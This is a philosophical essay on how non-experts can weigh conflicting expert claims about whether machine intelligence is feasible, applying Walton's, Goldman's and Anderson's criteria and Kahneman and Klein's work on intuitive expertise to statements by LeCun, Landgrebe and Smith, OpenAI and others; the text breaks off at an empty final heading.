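# Why expert disagreement about the feasibility of machine intelligence is hard to settle by appeal to authority

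## What are experts disagreeing about when they disagree over machine intelligence?

Machine intelligence is a machine's ability to match humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether anyone can build such a machine. Eminent people have said that it is impossible, that it is certain, and that it has some chance of arriving by a given year. Most people who need a view on the matter, such as a civil servant drafting a policy or a student choosing a career, cannot assess the technical case, so they tend to trust whoever seems best qualified. Philosophers call this an appeal to authority, which means accepting a claim because an expert asserts it, without assessing the expert's reasons. The experts have often been answering different questions, so it helps to see what they have claimed before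 asking whether such an appeal works.

On 16 September 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks, the technology behind these models. Ten days earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028 in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that machine intelligence is impossible,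 a thesis they have defended for years.

LeCun does not belong on the same side as Landgrebe and Smith, and it is doubtful that OpenAI belongs on the side opposite them.

### Three senses of "possible"

A *New York Times* interview with LeCun, which the blog New Savanna (2026) quotes, asks two things separately: whether anyone can create such a machine at all, and whether companies can get there with their current technology and concepts. Forecasters add a date. So the word "possible" can express any of these claims:

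- Possible in principle: some physical machine could have the ability, whether or not anyone ever learns how to build it.
- Feasible with known methods: people could build it by developing techniques that already exist, with more data, computing power and engineering, and without a fundamental discovery.
- Feasible by a given date: people will be able to build it by, say, 2040, using whatever methods they have by then.

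If machine intelligence is feasible with known methods, or by 2040, then it is also possible in principle. A sound argument that it is impossible in principle would therefore refute every forecast that it will be achieved. But accepting that it is possible in principle settles little about methods or dates, and a view about today's methods does not settle the date. Someone who expects those methods to fail can still expect success by 2040, because a better method may turn up in the meantime, while someone who thinks they are sufficient can consider 2040 too early because there will not be enough money or computing power.

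LeCun thinks human-level machine intelligence is possible but denies that known methods suffice to build it. Columbia Engineering reports that he called it achievable in a talk at Columbia University. At Sciences Po he granted that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge eventually, though not in the next three years. He objects to relying on text as the training data and next-word prediction as the method. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026), he argued in Delhi in February that training on text alone cannot reach human level, because all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in its first four years. He allows that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning, but says they fail to predict the consequences of actions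 in the physical world, where data is continuous and noisy. To make such predictions, he proposes "world models", systems that build an internal representation of their surroundings and use it to anticipate what will happen next. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build them.

The comparison of bytes applies only to training on text, and developers now train leading models on images and sound as well. LeCun's settled view is probably that LLMs are no path to human-level intelligence, but his wording varies. He told the *New York Times* in January that they are no such path, and he said in an April lecture that a new approach is needed, as Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports. In June, however, he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's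 *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Taken literally, that remark concedes that known methods could work and disputes only how soon.

Landgrebe and Smith contradict LeCun. They hold that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of systems as complex as human beings and their surroundings, and that no program will therefore reproduce human intelligence, by LeCun's methods or any others. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that their book had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. Smith had left room for this reading in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of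 the calculus, which he and his co-author did not expect soon. If Rapaport is right, "impossible" means only "not feasible with known methods", which is much closer to the view of LeCun, who also thinks the field needs new ideas.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a system that works under human supervision on research into deep learning and alignment (keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions). AI research is one occupation, and much of it consists of code and mathematics, both of which LeCun concedes LLMs do well. So he and OpenAI could both be right. An automated researcher made from LLMs might even find the new architecture that LeCun says the field lacks.

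Whether the target conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith's position depends on how much autonomy the system will have, and descriptions of this vary. The Decoder reported the original goal as a fully autonomous researcher that runs independent projects, and Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. Such a system would come close to the open-ended behaviour that Landgrebe and Smith say no program will achieve. A closely supervised system would conflict less with their position, since they call LLMs very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. OpenAI's present agents are supervised. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

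### Absolute and probabilistic claims

Experts also differ in how much room for error they leave. Some make absolute claims, using words like "impossible", "never" or "inevitable". Others make probabilistic claims, usually with a date, such as a 30% chance of reaching some milestone by 2035.

People on both sides make absolute claims. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Elon Musk responded that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. (Superintelligence usually means AI far more intelligent than humans.) In 2020, according to the Buffalo press release, Musk had said that AI would surpass human intelligence within five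 years. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was impressed by the proof and thinks superintelligence is near, but he rejects the view that it is inevitable as "lazy thinking", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

Machine intelligence could be neither impossible nor inevitable, so refuting one claim does not establish the other. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes a claimed proof that learning a human-like mind from data is computationally intractable, but grants that no proof of inevitability exists either. Wang's position lies between the two claims, since machine intelligence can be feasible and near and still depend on whether people decide to build it.

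Much public talk about machine intelligence is neither absolute nor probabilistic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. "Could" is compatible with a 2% chance and with a 90% chance. A target doesn't state a probability either, since a company may announce one that it has even odds of missing.

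| Who, and where | Statement | Sense of "possible" | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026 | Machine intelligence is impossible | In principle (Rapaport: only in practice) | Absolute, "no" |
| LeCun in Alliancy, September 2026 | LLMs are not a viable path to it | Known methods | Absolute, "no" |
| LeCun, same talk | Intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge | In principle, with no date | Probabilistic, without a number |
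| LeCun, same talk | It will not appear within three years | By a date | Absolute, "no" |
| Musk in University at Buffalo, speaking in 2020 | AI will surpass human intelligence within five years | By a date | Absolute, "yes" |
| Musk in Mint, November 2026 | Superintelligence has arrived | By a date, already past | Absolute, "yes" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | By a date, for one occupation | Target |
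| Pachocki in The Straits Times, November 2026 | AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 | By a date | Bare "could" |

LeCun appears in the table three times, with a different sense of "possible" each time, and his answers are consistent with one another. His "probably" is the closest thing in the table to a probability. Experts seldom volunteer numbers, so researchers ask for them in surveys, which requires specifying the event being predicted.

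### What would count as success

The longest-running series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones concern feasibility, so they could be met even if people chose not to use the machines. The two seem close, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

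An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the name HLMI, but for something easier: a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their definition has "most" instead of "every", requires the machine to match a typical human instead of beating human workers, and sets no condition on cost. A system that outdoes every accountant, lawyer and programmer but cannot repair a boiler would fail the ESPAI test, but it might pass Müller and Bostrom's, depending on how one counts professions.

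Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the name most people use, has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) defines it as an AI that could equal or exceed human intelligence, which is a more demanding standard. LeCun rejects the term altogether, arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialised and only looks general to us because we cannot imagine the problems we are unable to grasp.

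These differences alone can produce a disagreement. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that LeCun answered Musk's announcement by pointing out that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. He did not dispute the proof. Musk was judging machines by the hardest task they had completed, while LeCun was judging them by an easy task they still could not do. Under ESPAI's definition of HLMI, LeCun is right, because a single task that machines cannot do is enough to show that the milestone has not been reached. Under a definition that requires only superhuman results in some demanding intellectual field, Musk's position is defensible.

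### What an appeal to authority can do

Someone may know which claim is at issue and still be unable to judge it. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, gave the appeal to authority its Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, an argument addressed to modesty. It cites people whose learning, eminence or power has earned them a reputation, so that anyone who still disagrees looks insolent. Locke objected that other people's reluctance to contradict a great man does not make him right. He thought that only an argument from the nature of the matter itself brings knowledge.

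Taken strictly, that would leave most people ignorant of most things. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday reasoning, took a kinder view in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997). He gave the argument a standard form: E is an expert in a field, the claim A belongs to that field, E asserts A, and so one may plausibly accept A. The conclusion is reasonable but defeasible, which means that it stands until someone raises a doubt that the argument cannot meet. Walton supplied six critical questions for raising such doubts:

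1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
3. Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source?
5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
6. Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

Suppose a hiker wakes to find a bat biting her hand, and a doctor tells her to start rabies vaccination that day. She knows no virology, but she can ask most of Walton's questions. The doctor has the right training, gave the advice plainly and has nothing to gain. Any other doctor she telephones will give the same advice. Much of her reason to trust the advice comes from this agreement, because it lets her check the doctor without having to evaluate the medicine herself, and it would protect her even if this doctor were mediocre.

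A year later she tears a cartilage in her knee. One orthopaedic surgeon advises an operation and another, equally well qualified, advises exercises. The consistency question no longer helps her choose, because each surgeon's advice conflicts with the other's. Both surgeons satisfy the questions about training, field and honesty. The remaining question is about backup evidence, and both can cite some. To judge whose is better, she would have to weigh the clinical trials herself, and she went to the surgeons because she could not do that.

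A prestigious award doesn't tell people which expert on machine intelligence to believe, because winners of the same award can disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. After the release of ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio warned that AI was growing too powerful and might threaten humanity's future, but LeCun called that warning absurd.

One of Walton's questions, what the expert asserted, matters more here than in the clinic, where it is close to a formality. Anyone who cites LeCun for the view that machine intelligence is impossible gets the answer wrong, because he believes the opposite. So does anyone who cites OpenAI's target as a promise of HLMI by 2028. Careful reading removes disagreements of this sort, but not the one between LeCun, who thinks machines more intelligent than humans will probably come, and Landgrebe and Smith, who say they never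 will.

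## How can a non-expert choose between experts who contradict each other?

The hiker with two surgeons faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman called the novice/two-experts problem in *Experts* (2001). Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the disputed question or does not trust her opinion enough to test the experts against it. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and she has to decide before she could become an expert herself. Goldman asks whether she can be justified in trusting one more than the other.

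John Hardwig, another American philosopher, argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a layperson may lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Jurors judge eyewitnesses in a similar way. They did not see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees.

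The comparison is harder to apply to machine intelligence because nobody has established what makes a good judge of its feasibility, whereas jurors know what makes a good eyewitness. In Goldman's strong sense of "expert", experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions of their field and can use them to answer new ones. In his weak sense, they only need to know the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Nobody has yet verified whether machine intelligence is feasible, so a novice can at most confirm that LeCun, or Landgrebe and Smith, are experts on the question in the weak sense.

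Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these, but they raise the separate question of whether knowing AI makes anyone good at predicting its future. A novice can apply the other four without waiting to see whether old predictions come true.

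### Arguments and debating performance

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because she doesn't understand it or because she has no way to check it. A statement that she can check is exoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Few people today can tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know.

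Almost everyone lacks the knowledge to assess Landgrebe and Smith's central premise, that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of systems as complex as human beings. LeCun's remark that no car yet drives itself under all conditions is much easier to check. But a novice must also judge how strongly a premise supports the conclusion, and Goldman thinks novices are badly placed to do that too. The lack of such cars might show that machines lack some basic form of understanding, or only that robotics lags behind other branches of AI. Experts disagree about which it shows, so confirming the premise gives a novice little help in choosing between them.

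A novice who can't tell which expert's arguments are correct can still use what Goldman calls indirect justification. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never offers one in return. A plausible explanation is that the expert with the rebuttals knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive indicator.

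Goldman's method requires an exchange in which each side answers the other's points, and public disputes about machine intelligence seldom work that way. A novice who saw LeCun answer Musk's announcement with a remark about cars might conclude that LeCun had no reply to the proof, when the two men were applying different standards. Rapaport's reply to Landgrebe and Smith is closer to what Goldman has in mind, because Rapaport took up their argument and said how far he thought it went. But his reply narrows the dispute without showing a novice which of them has more expertise.

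Goldman also considers the speed and smoothness of an expert's answers. A quick reply to an objection may mean that the expert has thought it through before, or equally that she is a practised speaker. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can make money from it, as the sophists did in ancient Greece and expert witnesses do in court.

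Prominent people in AI get a lot of practice at arguing their case. LeCun has presented much the same one in Paris, in Delhi and at Brown, and founders have to persuade one investor after another. Anyone who does this for years will have a ready answer to the usual objections, whether or not the answer is good. Fluency therefore reflects how often someone argues in public, and a specialist who rarely does so will sound less fluent even if she is right.

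### Counting the experts on each side

Non-experts can count the experts on each side without technical knowledge, so counting looks more promising than judging the arguments. But how much weight each opinion deserves depends on how the expert formed it.

Suppose an expert would say "feasible" two times in three if machine intelligence is feasible, and one time in three if it is not. Hearing her say it is then twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this number, 2, the likelihood ratio of her statement. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, a novice multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

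odds after hearing the expert = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a non-expert starts at even odds (50%) that machine intelligence is feasible, and an expert who says "feasible" doubles her odds to 2 to 1 (67%). An equally reliable expert who says "infeasible" halves them, which returns her to even odds. If instead ten such experts independently conclude that it is feasible, her even odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 1 (99.9%).

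Now suppose that ten people would repeat whatever their leader said, like the guru's slavish followers in Goldman's example. Once the novice knows that the leader has said "feasible", she can be certain that each follower will say it too, whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio of each follower's statement is therefore 1, so the ten statements add nothing to the 2 to 1 that she got from the leader.

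Goldman shows that even a follower who echoes the leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no weight if the echo is as likely when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add weight, a follower must agree more often when the leader is right. If ten followers each agree 90% of the time when the leader is right and 80% when the leader is wrong, each contributes a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. These ratios multiply to about 3.2, provided the followers don't also copy one another.

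| Who says what, starting from even odds | Calculation | Odds that it is feasible | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert says "feasible" | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One says "feasible", one "infeasible" | 2 × ½ | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Ten independent experts say "feasible" | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| A leader and ten who always repeat the leader say "feasible" | 2 × 1¹⁰ | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A leader and ten who agree slightly more often when the leader is right say "feasible" | 2 × 1.125¹⁰ | 6.5 to 1 | 87% |
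| A leader and five who always repeat the leader say "feasible"; four independent experts say "infeasible" | 2 × 1⁵ × (½)⁴ | 1 to 8 | 11% |

In the bottom row, six out of ten experts say "feasible", but the novice should still lean heavily the other way. Similarly, Goldman writes that he would not side with creation scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creation scientists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

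The arithmetic also shows how strong an assumption full independence is. If 1,000 fully independent experts split 505 to 495, the majority of ten would again give odds of 1,024 to 1. A near-tie shouldn't make anyone that confident, in large part because no field contains a thousand people who formed their opinions separately.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's opinion can add to the first's. The second expert may have independent evidence, such as her own experiment. Or she may look for weaknesses in the first expert's reasons and agree only because they hold up. Rapaport tested Landgrebe and Smith's argument in this second way. He conceded at most that machine intelligence is impossible in practice, and that concession counts for more than an admirer's endorsement would, because he was prepared to reject the whole argument.

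It is difficult to say how many AI researchers meet either condition. Many learned the same methods from a small number of teachers, and they watch the same systems improve. People also choose their jobs, and someone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible is unlikely to join a company that exists to build it. One could therefore have predicted that most of the company's staff would call it feasible. According to *Belief dependence* (2019), if an observer could have been certain in advance that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief counts for only as much as one person's belief. By that standard, a thousand optimists in AI companies provide much less evidence than a thousand independent verdicts would. The contributors to a volume of essays against machine intelligence also count for less if the editor chose them for their scepticism.

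In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, that a wholly dependent opinion never adds any evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and finds his examples of the guru and the rumour-mongers unconvincing. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers usually choose whom to follow. If ten capable people were free to follow anyone and all chose the same researcher, their choice is some evidence that she is good, and a novice might reasonably treat her word as worth 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

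*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, discusses Coady's criticisms together with an argument by the American philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Lackey argues that the term "dependent" covers too much. A person can get a belief entirely from someone else and still have checked that the source is reliable, watched for signs of error and been ready to defend the belief. Such a person's agreement carries some weight. Someone who does none of this merely repeats the belief, and probably should not have been counted as an expert in the first place.

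Goldman could accept much of this. A follower who would have dropped the belief on noticing an error is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong, so she is not a non-discriminating reflector, and his formula already gives her agreement some weight. And if the novice has already raised her opinion of the leader because the followers chose that leader, she learns nothing further when they repeat the leader's verdict on machine intelligence. I think Coady and Lackey have the stronger case on the general principle, but Goldman's warning about large numbers still holds.

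Coady uses the economics of information cascades to show what is true in that warning. In a cascade, people speak in turn, and each has heard everyone before. Take experts whose private judgement is worth 2 to 1, as before, and suppose the first two say "feasible". The odds are now 4 to 1. If the third expert's own work points the other way, she halves those odds to 2 to 1 in favour, so she also says "feasible". Everyone after her is in the same position. Ten experts end up agreeing, though none of them follows the others slavishly, and a novice has learned only what the first two thought. If machine intelligence is in fact infeasible, there is a one in nine chance that both of them misjudged it and started a false consensus. Coady still offers a qualified defence of siding with the majority, and for a novice with no other information a large majority is better than nothing.

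### Credentials and Anderson's criteria

Goldman treats degrees, posts and prizes as another form of agreement among experts. Established researchers certify newcomers who have mastered the methods the field considers fundamental and accept what it considers basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder understands neural networks. But if the field as a whole is too hopeful about what those networks can do, the holder may have picked up that optimism in training.

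The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful than Goldman. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge which scientists to believe, and she tests this on global warming, where she finds it easy. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, sets out her four criteria:

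- Expertise: academic credentials, with those in the relevant field counting for more than those outside it.
- Honesty: no record of deceit, no habit of misrepresenting opponents and no conflict of interest that gives reason for doubt.
- Epistemic responsibility: the expert answers objections. Someone who simply repeats a claim after others have challenged it is guilty of what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality.
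- Consensus: the experts who pass the other tests agree.

The consensus criterion applies only when there is a consensus, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until one exists. That is sensible advice for people who do not have to act on the question, but a civil servant who has to draft a policy this year cannot follow it, since leaving machine intelligence out of the policy is also a decision.

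The criterion of expertise assumes agreement about which field the question belongs to. Bennett cites the political theorist Melissa Lane's point that credentials help when qualified scientists face crackpots, but not when several disciplines claim the same subject. His example is whether children should attend primary school in person during a pandemic. Machine intelligence is at least as hard to assign to one field. LeCun, a computer scientist, argues from what a small child sees, which is a matter for psychologists, while Smith, a philosopher, argues about the limits of mathematical modelling. The philosopher Johnny Brennan worries about "epistemic trespassers", people with impressive credentials who speak outside their subject, and Bennett replies that Anderson could simply strike non-specialists off her list. For machine intelligence, that might leave an empty list, or one whose membership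 depends on who drew it up.

Brennan raises a related objection to the criterion of responsibility: a novice can't tell whether a dissenter has answered her critics adequately without already knowing what the field has settled. Bennett doesn't think this is fatal, because a novice can read enough to learn how far scientists agree. That works for global warming, where there is a consensus to look up, but not for machine intelligence. A novice can still count it against someone if he only repeats himself, but Rapaport, LeCun, and Landgrebe and Smith all give arguments, so this test excludes none of them.

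Honesty is the only criterion that doesn't require consensus, because fraud and conflicts of interest can come to light even when experts agree on nothing else. But it is of little help in the debate over machine intelligence, because the main opponents seem to be sincere.

### Interests, and statements against them

Goldman says that if one of two experts has a reason to mislead and the other has none, a non-expert should trust the one who has none. He adds that an interest can distort an honest expert's judgement too. He cites a 1999 study that compared reports on new cancer drugs by type of sponsor. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to sponsor work on drugs that already looked good, but knowing only the sponsor would still have helped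 a reader guess the conclusion.

Both sides of the debate over machine intelligence have something at stake. Laboratories raise money on the prospect of it, and a company that promises an automated researcher by 2028 gives investors a reason to keep funding it until then. Critics have reputations and books to protect. Having published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith would risk their reputations by saying that machines might. But Landgrebe also founded an AI company, which one would expect to make him friendlier to the technology. LeCun says that machine intelligence is coming and that LLMs won't deliver it, and he gains if people believe both claims because his company is building an alternative to LLMs.

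Having a stake in the question doesn't make an expert wrong. A novice who ignored everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who know the subject, including everyone who has worked with unreleased models. Goldman notes that a whole research community can also share a bias, for instance when its members exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to win funding. Other experts in the field will then confirm the exaggeration, so counting how many agree will mislead the novice further.

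A common remedy is to give extra weight to statements against interest, and likelihood ratios show why this can work. Suppose a laboratory employee with an interest in machine intelligence being feasible would say "feasible" 95% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it is not. That statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely changes the odds. But she would say "infeasible" 5% of the time if machine intelligence is feasible and 10% of the time if it is not, so that statement shifts the odds by a factor of 2 against feasibility, as much as a disinterested expert's opinion would.

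On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which looks like a statement of this sort. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

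It is hard to count the signatories' request as a sacrifice. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Such a company loses by slowing down alone and may gain from a rule that also binds its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, and he described pacing as "in everyone's interest".

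Even if supporting the letter was a sacrifice, the sacrifice concerned regulation. The letter bears on machine intelligence because it suggests that AI may soon take over its own development, and a company looking for investors has no reason to keep that quiet. The suggestion is also cautious. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the endorsement in which OpenAI wrote that acceleration "may be so high" at some point that the world will need to pace it. Someone who put the chance at 5% could agree with that. The 1,134 signatures are also not 1,134 separate judgements, since everyone signed the same text, though loyalty to a single leader is unlikely to explain agreement across rival companies.

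A non-expert can use Bennett's distinction between believing what experts report and doing what they recommend. A cancer patient may believe everything her doctor says about the treatments and still reject his advice because he has misjudged what matters to her. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is mainly a recommendation. A reader can endorse it as a precaution while doubting that machine intelligence is near, or expect machine intelligence soon but oppose the letter because she wants the benefits quickly.

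Yann LeCun's career helps test whether an expert's opinion follows his financial interest. He was already arguing that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Now that he runs AMI Labs, the same argument helps his own company. His opinion stayed the same when his financial interest changed, which is some reason to think that money did not produce it. It is harder to rule out the influence of his reputation, because he was developing and defending an alternative to LLMs in both jobs.

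## Does knowing AI make someone reliable about its future?

Track records may be the best evidence that Goldman's novice can get about an expert. Nobody has one for predicting the arrival of machine intelligence, which will happen once if at all. A novice can still find out whether this is the kind of event that people learn to predict from experience, and how well people who know AI have done on smaller forecasts whose dates have passed.

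### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for showing how badly intuition can fail, while Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell from small signs that a house was likely to collapse. They expected to disagree but ended up agreeing on most points, as they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

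They describe skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse in a neonatal ward sees that an infant has an infection before the blood test turns positive, in much the same way that she would see that a friend looked tired, and she may be unable to say what she noticed. People develop this kind of skill only under two conditions:

- A regular environment: signs that people can observe now have a stable relationship to what happens later.
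- A chance to learn: people practise for a long time and get feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses and fire commanders work in situations with regular patterns and have the chance to learn them. People who pick shares lack the regularity, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-range political forecasters seem to lack it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over many years and found that their long-term ones were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee.

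Nobody who forecasts the date of machine intelligence gets quick feedback. A researcher who says 2045 may have to wait until 2045 to learn whether she was right, and she won't get a second attempt. It is harder to say how regular the environment is. When developers train a language model with more data and computing power, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, so developers can forecast the result of a large training run from small ones. But nobody has found a comparable curve relating those errors to the ability to do every job that people do. The two conditions are also connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

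AI researchers do get plenty of feedback on other things, such as whether a new training method works, which they learn within days or weeks. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think most professionals have it. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at short-term tasks can make a professional overconfident about long-term ones, because the feeling of confidence is the same in both. Kahneman had this feeling when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate, and he kept feeling this even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

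Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Forecasts about AI can also help make themselves come true, though to a lesser degree. Someone who persuades investors that machine intelligence is near attracts money that may speed its arrival, so a correct forecast wouldn't prove that he read the evidence well.

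All this concerns intuitive judgement. A forecaster who builds an explicit model and tests its parts relies less on intuition, and Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical methods can detect weak regularities that people miss. How an expert arrived at a date therefore matters.

### Judging the task by its features

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different kinds of experts. Those who studied clinical psychologists thought poorly of it, while those who studied physicists thought highly of it. Shanteau found real skill among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians and nurses were good at some of their tasks and bad at others, so Shanteau listed them in both groups.

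He then looked for features of a task that separate the two groups. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used his list to judge forecasts of when AI would match human cognitive ability. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they concluded that only one feature clearly favoured the forecasters, that everyone expects some errors. The middle column below applies the list to machine intelligence. The last column applies it to a much smaller task, predicting the best score any AI system will reach within a year on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

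| Feature that helps experts | Date of machine intelligence | Best benchmark score in a year's time |
|---|---|---|
| The subject matter stays the same | No, methods keep changing | Partly: the test stays the same, the systems don't |
| The task concerns things, not behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | No | Mostly |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Doubtful | Often, from the recent trend |
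| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | No | Yes |
| Feedback is available | Not until the event | Within a year |
| Objective analysis is possible | Very little | Yes, from past scores |
| The problem splits into parts | Partly | Partly |
| Decision aids are common | No | Some, such as trend lines |

Armstrong and Sotala add that experts can make their forecasts more reliable by splitting the problem into parts or by practising on related questions that give feedback. They were surprised at how few did so. Some of the forecasts they read were based only on the forecaster's feelings.

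The checklist gives a reason for doubt but doesn't show how much doubt is warranted. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) grants that AI seems to be among the subjects experts predict badly, but notes that they predict some things well, including chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson. It adds that individual forecasts can be wrong by decades while the whole collection remains informative.

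### Which expertise the question calls for

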